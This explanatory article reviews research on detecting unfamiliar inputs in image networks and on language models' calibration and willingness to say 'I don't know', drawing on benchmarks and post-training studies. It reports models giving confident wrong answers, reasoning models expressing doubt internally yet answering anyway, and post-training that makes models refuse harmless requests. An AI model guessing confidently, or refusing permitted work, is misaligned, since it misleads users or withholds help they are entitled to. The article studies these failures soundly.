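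The decline also depended on the detector. It was large for SCALE and ReAct, which adjust the strongest feature activations and work best on networks trained in the standard way, but negligible for GRAM, which compares statistical patterns across many layers. The combination of training recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

The arithmetic above cannot fully explain the pattern, because when Krumpl and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for correctly and wrongly classified familiar images, both figures rose and then fell. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy and detection moved together on small datasets but in opposite directions on large ones. According to Krumpl and colleagues, Wang and colleagues missed the initial rise because they compared a narrow set of models.

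These results are compatible with those of Vaze and colleagues. A deeper ResNet trained in the usual way probably learns more features that distinguish objects, which would improve both accuracy and detection. A recipe like CutMix can raise accuracy without adding such features. Poor accuracy therefore suggests poor detection, but among good classifiers a small gain in accuracy is a weak guide to how well they will detect new classes.

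### Pretraining on more varied images

A developer can also pretrain the network on a much broader collection before teaching it the classes of interest. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used vision transformers, a kind of image network, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. These models raised the best AUROC for separating the classes in CIFAR-100 from those in CIFAR-10 from 0.85 to 0.96. Pretraining without labels raised AUROC on genetic sequences from 0.66 to 0.77.

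But some of the "new" classes may have been in the pretraining data. CIFAR-10 contains common animals and vehicles, and ImageNet-21k probably includes most of them. Vaze and colleagues noticed the same problem with a transformer in their own tests. When Li and colleagues compared 54 models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k were about as accurate as other strong models but much better at detecting a set of new classes drawn from ImageNet-21k itself. This kind of pretraining is useful if it covers the objects that will turn up in practice. These results are weaker evidence that it helps with objects missing from both training stages.

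More recent work uses DINOv2 and DINOv3, Meta networks trained on very large collections of unlabelled images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DINOv3's features can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs well without further training of the network. With the smallest version tested and a detector called ReSCOPED, AUROC averaged 0.975 on small benchmarks but only 0.614 on a harder test with 200 ImageNet classes as the known ones. On that test, the gap between ReSCOPED and simple Mahalanobis distance shrank from 0.093 with the smallest network to 0.005 with the largest, so the choice of detector mattered less as the network grew.

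*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) compared many pretrained networks as the basis for finding defects in industrial inspection. The ImageNet accuracy achieved with a network's features explained 91% of the variation in how well it detected anomalies. But nearly all the networks had an AUROC above 0.98, so the differences were small.

Li and colleagues also found that larger models detect unfamiliar images better. The table gives FPR95 for maximum softmax probability.

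| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-18 | Largest DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| New classes from ImageNet-21k | 83% | 56% |
| Textures | 71% | 48% |

The largest DINOv2 model had more parameters and far more training images than ResNet-18, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of model size and training data.

To estimate how much further detection could improve, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of twelve models, a simple classifier that learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using labelled examples of both. Even with the features of the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on the new ImageNet classes was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, because no detector can separate images whose features are indistinguishable. But the figure is an estimate, because the oracle was linear and a more flexible classifier might find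 differences that it missed.

Ordinary detectors did considerably worse than the oracle at every size. Much of the gap disappeared when the researchers used unfamiliar images to select the relevant features. The larger models had therefore learned much of the information needed to recognise new classes, but the ordinary detectors did not isolate the features that contained it.

### Models that estimate how likely an image is

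A generative model can estimate how likely a new image is under the distribution of its training images. Although this seems a more direct way to detect unfamiliar images than a classifier's confidence, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that likelihood alone could not identify the training data or similar inputs. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. For one family of models, the paper showed that this would happen whatever the parameter values, so more training could not fix it.

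Likelihood can be misleading even when the model is perfect. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while unfamiliar inputs follow one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Likelihood is highest at 0, where the unfamiliar inputs are concentrated, so they tend to have higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. Using likelihood to tell the two apart gives an AUROC of about 0.30, which is worse than guessing.

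Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that failures on real images instead occur because the models have estimated the distribution wrongly. They also prove that no detection method can guarantee results better than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs matter.

Li and colleagues found a case where a model that fitted the familiar data more closely was worse at detection, the opposite of what might be expected if estimation errors are to blame. They used Mahalanobis distance, which amounts to a generative model with one bell curve around each class's features. They gradually replaced its measured covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every direction in the features alike. The model fitted familiar images less and less well, but its AUROC on new ImageNet classes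 rose at every step. *Decodable but Not Detectable* derived a mechanism consistent with this result.

The example with one wide and one narrow feature shows how a worse fit can improve detection. The table gives the share of familiar images that would look more unusual than a given new image, assuming the features follow bell curves. A lower share means better detection.

| New image | Measured covariance | Identity matrix |
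|---|---|---|
| Differs by 10 on the wide feature only | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Differs by 2 on the narrow feature only | 0.03% | 70% |

The measured covariance gives little weight to differences on the wide feature, because familiar images also vary a lot on it. Using the identity matrix instead improves detection if new classes differ mainly on such features, but makes it much worse if they differ on narrow ones. The new ImageNet classes were presumably more like the case in the first row.

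More training data would normally bring the measured covariance closer to the true one, so in principle it could make a Mahalanobis detector worse at recognising some new classes. Li and colleagues did not test this, since they changed the covariance directly and kept the data the same.

Their results with other generative models were mixed. They trained models of different sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The models that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, models that fitted better had lower AUROCs. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well with iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals.

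### When more data helps and when it can harm

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that extra classes should help, because they force a network to learn more specific features. Researchers tested this with CIFAR-100, using ten classes as known and another ten as new. They trained one network on only the known classes and another on those plus the remaining 80. Both networks' novelty scores were based on the largest logit among the ten known classes. The extra classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

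With the 80 extra classes, the network had to learn features that distinguish the known classes from many other things. None of the extra classes were among the new classes used for testing, so the network had not simply learned to recognise those. In the experiment with aeroplanes, cats and trucks, adding foxes and wolves could have had a similar effect. The network would have needed features such as the shape of the muzzle to distinguish them from cats, and those features might also have distinguished the dogs from cats.

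The extra classes have to be relevant, however. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It put bottles and cans in the third class because they resemble cups, but did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) used generative models to detect unfamiliar medical images. Combining many medical datasets into one training set often made detection worse, although a model trained on a large set of tissue images was better at detecting abnormal blood cells than one trained on blood cells.

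Further training on a narrower set of classes can also undo some of the benefit of broad pretraining. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 was much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than other pretrained networks. When the researchers trained it further to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, its performance fell on three of four collections of unfamiliar images. This training used over a million labelled images, but it rewarded only the features that separate those classes and may have weakened others that were useful for recognising new classes.

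The evidence on adding more examples of the same classes is mixed. In the medical study, models trained on healthy blood cells got better at detection as their training sets grew, but needed about 10,000 images to come close to the model trained on tissue. The digit classifiers that Raina and Schmah trained from scratch also mostly improved with more training images. Detection got worse in the Bayesian last-layer experiment by Li and colleagues, where the features were fixed and extra data could only sharpen the boundaries between known classes.

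The amount of reference data given to a detector can also affect how well it works. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) varied the number of familiar images given to several detectors. One, NAC, worked best with only 2% of the training images, while the paper's own method performed well at almost every sample size.

More examples of the same classes therefore seem most likely to hurt when the network can't learn new features from them. There is little evidence that they hurt a network that learns its features from scratch. But if a cat-and-dog classifier has to recognise when an animal is unfamiliar, a thousand photographs of foxes and wolves would probably help more than another thousand of cats and dogs.

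## Language models as they grow: more knowledge and fewer refusals to guess

The developer of an image classifier can list every class in its training data. Nobody can write such a list for a language model trained on much of the public internet, and even someone with a copy of all the text would struggle to say which questions are unfamiliar to the model. The problem 48,311 × 7,206 may appear nowhere online, though the model has seen many others like it. The model may also have learned almost nothing about an obscure tax rule that appears in a dozen documents.

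Unlike the cat-and-dog classifier, a language model can answer "I don't know." Researchers test this by asking models questions they should not be able to answer and counting how often the models decline. Larger models can answer more questions correctly, but studies disagree about whether they are also better at declining the questions they can't.

### Substitutes for an unfamiliar input

Obscure facts are the easiest substitute to collect. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used software to write 6,000 short questions from authoritative sources on law, health, software and other fields, and filtered them to challenge leading models. Fewer than 2% of the answers first became public in 2025, so most of the facts were probably in the training text. A wrong answer usually means that the model did not retain the fact, rather than that the fact was absent from the training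 text.

Invented entities are closer to a novel class, because no training document describes them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes ALCUNA, a dataset of questions about real and fictional species that provides some properties of related species. A model should decline to answer when those properties aren't enough to determine the answer.

Events after the training cutoff are also new to a model, but questions about them can look familiar. A model that learned who held an office in 2024 can give the same name when asked who holds it now, even if someone else has since taken over. The more often that name appeared in its training text, the more confident the model is likely to be in its answer.

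Questions with missing information test something different. If an owner gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, nobody can answer without the dog's weight. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate this from ignorance by splitting uncertainty into three parts:

total = residual aleatoric + specification + epistemic

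Specification uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that would disappear, on average, if the user said exactly what they meant. Suppose someone asks "Who won the race?" and could equally well mean either of two races with different winners. A model that can correctly name the winner of each race has an entropy of 1 bit over the answer, all of it specification uncertainty. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero, so training it on more races would not help, and it has to detect that the question is incomplete.

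Vashurin and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of intact and damaged questions. Specification uncertainty detected the damaged ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, depending on the models used. Epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.53, close to guessing. A model could therefore be good at recognising gaps in its own knowledge but poor at spotting gaps in a question, or the reverse.

### Probabilities, stated confidence and refusals

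Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three ways in which a language model can indicate confidence. The most direct is the probability it assigns to its answer. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × …

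If an answer's two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying them gives the answer a probability of 0.72. Longer answers tend to have smaller products, so researchers often adjust for length. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4 and "It is Paris" 0.3, its confidence that the answer is Paris is at least 0.7. Some researchers therefore sample many answers and group them by meaning.

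A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure", or show it by hedging or declining to answer. These signals may disagree. For example, a model's probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is far too high. Most users see only the text, so well-calibrated probabilities help them only if they affect what the model writes.

Developers publish little about this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. That makes it hard to know whether older findings about calibration and model size still hold for the newest models.

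### Why predicting text rewards calibrated probabilities

During its main training, a base model predicts the next token and receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose "north" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "south" follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives "north" a probability of p, its average penalty is:

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

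This comes to 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.61 when p is 0.7 and 0.93 when p is 0.95. It is lowest when p is exactly 0.7, the true frequency, so training penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

A larger model can fit such frequencies more closely and distinguish more contexts, so we would expect calibration to improve as models grow. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger base models were better calibrated than smaller ones, though Kirichenko and colleagues describe this result as depending on the right prompt. In 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues studied when calibration also emerges over the meanings of answers. This is less obvious because the training penalty applies to individual tokens.

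The penalty encourages calibration only on text like the training data. No document describes an invented species, so training does not directly test the probabilities a model gives when asked about one. The model extrapolates from questions about real species, and those questions usually have answers.

Calibrated probabilities also don't guarantee an honest reply. People who write about a village bridge usually know when it opened, so training text rarely answers that question with "I don't know". Suppose a base model spreads its probability evenly over 100 plausible years, one of which is right. Giving each year a 1% chance is well calibrated, but the reader sees only the one date the model writes, which is 99% likely to be wrong. Developers rely on post-training to teach the model to admit such uncertainty, although post-training can also reward confident guesses.

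### An early warning and a broader test

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more instructable models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. This finding is about how the models responded, so it is compatible with larger base models having better-calibrated probabilities. The study covered both increases in size and training to follow instructions, which can have different effects.

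AbstentionBench helps separate the two. Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta built it from 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that models should decline to answer. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others are subjective or unclear, lack necessary information, or have answers that changed after the models were trained.

To find questions whose answers had changed, the researchers compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a current-affairs dataset. To create questions with missing information, they deleted everything before the final question in maths and science problems. They mixed the unanswerable questions with answerable ones because a model that declined everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

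A response counted as abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed real uncertainty, asked for clarification or corrected a false premise. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions included the dataset's label for whether the tested model should abstain, which could have biased its judgements towards that label.

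The main measure was recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, at 0.71, and GPT-4o had 0.69. Results varied greatly between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Most models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

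### Model size and post-training in AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues compared Meta's own Llama Instruct models and concluded that size had almost no effect on abstention. But they also tested base models and Tülu 3, a series built from the same Llama 3.1 base models, with a copy saved after each stage of post-training. The table gives average recall for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

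| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.49 | – |
| Tülu, after worked examples | 0.43 | 0.57 | – |
| Tülu, after human preferences | 0.53 | 0.67 | – |
| Tülu, after RLVR | 0.51 | 0.66 | – |
| Meta's Instruct models | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The bottom row supports the conclusion that size made little difference. In the Tülu rows, however, the 70B model leads by 14 or 15 points at every stage. Whether larger models are better at declining to answer may therefore depend on the kind of post-training. Part of the 70B model's lead may come from Tülu's training data, which included examples from CoCoNot, one of the collections in AbstentionBench. The larger model may have learned more from those examples.

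Post-training affects recall even when model size stays fixed. In the 8B column, Meta's version had a recall of 0.66 and the finished Tülu version 0.51, although both started from the same base model. That gap is as large as the one between the two sizes of Tülu.

Training on worked examples and then on human preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question. The main exception was questions with missing context, on which the 8B Tülu model got much worse after training on the worked examples. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples may have included too few such questions. They also found that RLVR reduced abstention, though only by one or two points when averaged over all the datasets.

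These averages are an imperfect measure of how well models recognise novelty. Of the benchmark's 30 test sets, 12 concern missing context, and even ALCUNA's questions about fictional species are classed that way. A poor average may therefore reflect a failure to notice incomplete questions more than a failure to recognise unfamiliar subjects.

The FreshQA results fit better with the concern that more knowledge can make a model falsely confident. Models that were more accurate on questions whose answers had not changed tended to be worse at declining to answer questions whose answers had changed. This may be because a model that remembers more facts also remembers more outdated ones. But the finding is only a correlation across models that differed in many ways, and the correlation was reversed on maths problems with missing information.

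### Reasoning models that notice a problem and answer anyway

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were made from. The two models in each pair have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the differences between them.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
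| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, made from it | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other, while accuracy rose slightly. Abstention got worse even on maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem. However, OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, so reasoning models are not always poor at abstaining.

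When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention got worse on one set of maths problems and did not improve on another. The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning but not in its final answer. Instructions describing when to decline increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless refusals.

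Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found that size did help when reasoning models were explicitly told to reply "I don't know" to problems they could not solve. The researchers used maths problems made unanswerable in several ways, such as by deleting key information. The table gives the share of these problems on which each model correctly abstained.

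| Model family | Smaller model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 21% (7B) | 37% |
| Qwen3 | 47% (8B) | 54% |

The smaller Qwen3 model still did better than the larger R1-Distill model, so training method mattered at least as much as doubling the size. On a simpler set of problems, the larger model in each family scored only two or three points higher.

Liu and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had detected the missing information. Some models had repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted this reasoning and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained at some point in more than half the cases. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal features to tell answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers were more than 80% accurate.

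So the models often contained the information needed to abstain but did not use it, much as image networks can contain features that ordinary novelty scores do not use. Liu and colleagues built a method that monitors a language model's internal features and prompts it to abstain when they suggest a problem is unanswerable. The method raised correct abstention in the 7B model from 21% to 74%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 70% to 67%.

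### The same number of errors from different habits

Counting wrong answers does not show whether a model recognises the questions it cannot answer. Suppose three models are each asked 100 questions, and every guess is wrong. Model A answers 40 correctly, guesses on half of the other 60 and declines the rest, so it makes 30 errors. Model B answers 70 correctly and never declines, guessing on all of the other 30, so it also makes 30 errors. Model C answers 70 correctly and, like model A, guesses on half of the rest, so it makes 15 errors.

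AA-Omniscience uses two measures that tell these models apart. The hallucination rate is the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partly correct answer. The net score gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

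net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Declined | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Net score | 10 | 40 | 55 |

Model B is more useful than model A on these questions because it gives more correct answers for the same number of errors. But neither model knows any answers about invented species. If both kept their guessing habits on such questions, B would answer all of them wrongly and A would answer half of them wrongly. B's higher net score therefore reflects knowledge that would not help it there.

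Two models from different companies came close to this pattern. Jackson and colleagues reported that Grok 4 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 64%, which works out at about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4 and had a net score of 13, which implies about 53 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions correctly but made about as many errors, because it gave wrong answers to about 85% of the questions it did not get right.

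Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 give a cleaner comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 12.8% and a hallucination rate of 80% for the 4B model, and 14.7% and 82% for the 9B model. Both therefore gave about 70 wrong answers per 100 questions. The larger model answered slightly more questions correctly, but was no more likely to decline a question when it didn't have the right answer.

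In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5 scored higher overall with 397 billion parameters (−30) than with 27 billion (−42). The article attributes gaps of this kind to knowledge, which tends to increase with model size. It is unclear from the net score alone whether the larger model also guessed less.

### Small models that decline

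A model can score well on AA-Omniscience despite knowing very little. A model that declined every question would score 0. MiniCPM5-1B, with 1 billion parameters, scored −1 by declining most questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. MiniCPM5-1B also scored higher than the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, which surely knew far more.

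The testers tell models to answer only when confident, and the net score rewards doing so. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, giving it changes the score by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. A model that estimated p accurately and maximised its expected score would therefore answer only when p was above 0.5. Yet only about 17% of the answers Qwen3.5 9B gave were correct, so it either overestimated p or did not take it into account.

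The hallucination rate also doesn't measure whether a model declines the right questions, since a model that declines all of them has a rate of zero. In results from Artificial Analysis (2026), MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the full set right, so about 28% of its attempts were correct. If it had picked which questions to attempt at random, it would probably have got about 28% right by attempting all of them. That is implausible for a model with 2.6 billion parameters, given that Qwen3.5 9B got only 16%. MiniCPM5-2B therefore probably declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

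A small model can therefore identify some of the questions it would get wrong. Testers could measure this properly by making each model answer the questions it had declined and checking how often those answers were wrong. This would also distinguish a model that declines selectively from one that has learned to decline almost everything.

### What the newest models do

The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and about 9 questions that it declined or got partly right. So even the most knowledgeable model gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it did not get right.

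Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. On the earlier version of the test, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for another Google model. The change in questions seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, so Google probably changed how readily its models decline to answer. High capability does not have to come with constant guessing, although the trend Zhou and colleagues found might suggest that it does.

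The hallucination rate still has to be read alongside accuracy, because it covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and these change as models learn. A model with 79% accuracy has only the hardest fifth of the questions left, while one with 15% accuracy still has many easier ones. Models may be worse at recognising their ignorance on some subjects than on others, as people may be, so a higher rate would not necessarily mean that a model had become more willing to guess.

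None of these comparisons isolates the effect of more training text. Different sizes of one model family are usually trained on similar text, so comparing them mainly tests the number of parameters. The Tülu models show the effect of post-training, and new generations of models tend to differ from old ones in text, size and post-training all at once. To isolate the effect of the text, a developer could save copies of one base model at several points in its training, give each the same post-training, then ask all of them about species that do not exist.

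## Language models after post-training: rewards that favour confident answers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early example of calibration getting worse with further training. OpenAI used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to test GPT-4 before and after post-training. It compared the probability the model gave each of the four options with how often that option was right. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the error was 0.074.

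Post-training rewarded GPT-4 for replies that people preferred, rather than simply giving it more of the same data. This improved some answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the post-trained model did much better. However, GPT-4's probabilities became a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

The exam covers ordinary subjects, so this result concerns calibration rather than novelty awareness. To judge how post-training might affect answers to unfamiliar questions, we need to know which part of it caused the change in calibration.

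### What each kind of post-training rewards

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to predict each reply token by token. The penalty is still −ln p, which rewards accurate probabilities on questions like those in the training examples.

RLHF uses comparisons instead. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores replies. The language model then writes new replies, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler alternative that needs no reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of replies, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other, compared with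 the starting model.

RLVR replaces people's preferences with an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times and gets 1 for each right attempt and 0 for each wrong one. GRPO then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

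advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A right answer gets the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.3 or 0.99, so the reward doesn't favour accurate probabilities.

### How rewards push probability onto one answer

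Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training then maximises:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how much it counts. The best possible new model has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose a base model is asked whether various old mills stand on the north or south bank of a river. It gives "north" a probability of 0.7 each time, and "north" is right 70% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. An automatic check then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell the mills apart, "north" earns 0.7 on average and "south" earns 0.3. The difference is 0.4, so the formula multiplies the odds of "north", initially 0.7/0.3, by exp(0.4/β).

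| β | Probability of "north" | How often "north" is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.70 | 70% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 70% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 70% | 0.29 |

The model has become both more accurate and more overconfident without learning anything about individual mills. This happens because answering "north" every time gets an average reward of 0.70, while answering "north" 70% of the time and "south" 30% of the time gets only 0.58.

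*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that when training has no such penalty, the best model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This claim is slightly too strong, because a model that spread its probability over several correct responses would get the same reward. But if a problem has only one correct final answer, both models would still put all their probability on that answer.

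Ma and colleagues also explain why this could cause trouble on unfamiliar inputs. A model's probabilities change gradually as its input changes, so a model that is nearly certain about a training problem will also be nearly certain about slightly different ones. But the correct answer can change abruptly even when the problem changes only slightly, so the model may be nearly certain of a wrong answer.

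Training on preferences can have a similar effect. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates on the preferred answer and ignores alternatives that may be correct.

### Rewards for confident wording

Leng and colleagues found that reward models often score confidently worded replies higher, whether or not they are correct (cited in Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*).

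Even a small bias of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose a base model hedges half its answers on some subject, and the reward model scores confident wording 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a confident reply by exp(5), or about 148, so the model ends up hedging less than 1% of the time.

But the bias depends on what people reward. The GPT-4 report notes that models can also become too cautious after RLHF, refusing harmless requests or hedging too much.

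### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models also rewards guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

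They propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the instructions. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table gives the average score for a wild guess at, say, the opening year of an obscure bridge, and for an answer that is 80% likely to be right. Abstaining always scores 0.

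| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess with a 1% chance | Answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.96 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.90 | −1.00 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to the row for t = 0.5.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could give partial credit, but an admission of ignorance might still score lower under its rubric than a reply with invented facts.

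Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) creates the same incentive to guess whenever declining to answer scores 0, as a wrong answer does. But Kalai and colleagues did not test whether a model trained under different grading guesses less. In AbstentionBench, RLVR lowered abstention by only a point or two on average, so the incentive may be weaker in practice than in theory.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated base model must make some things up. Their theorem covers facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once estimates how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The model's error rate must be at least roughly that share. Suppose 20% of 100 million training examples about birthdays are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. For a perfectly calibrated model, the error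 rate is then at least 18%, with a probability of at least 99%.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer match the training text, where people usually give an answer. In this sense, a model must depart somewhat from the base model's calibration to abstain honestly. This departure is harmful when it makes the model more confident in answers it has no grounds for.

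### Which stage of training does the damage?

The GPT-4 result has held up in several newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. They also tested the post-trained versions without the chat format, which labels text as the user's or the assistant's. The table gives ECE.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
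|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised accuracy in every case, but it also raised ECE, and the chat format raised it slightly further. In each family, the larger model was better calibrated after post-training.

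*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about Qwen3. It found that post-trained versions were better calibrated than base versions across model sizes, with three ways of measuring confidence. The post-trained versions' confidence was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both studies used Qwen3, so the disagreement probably comes from how they posed the questions and measured confidence.

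Nakkiran and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which training stage caused miscalibration. The base version and the one with only SFT were better calibrated than the one that also had DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT still penalises inaccurate probabilities and DPO does not. They also found that even base models with 1 billion parameters or fewer were very well calibrated, so good calibration may not require a large model.

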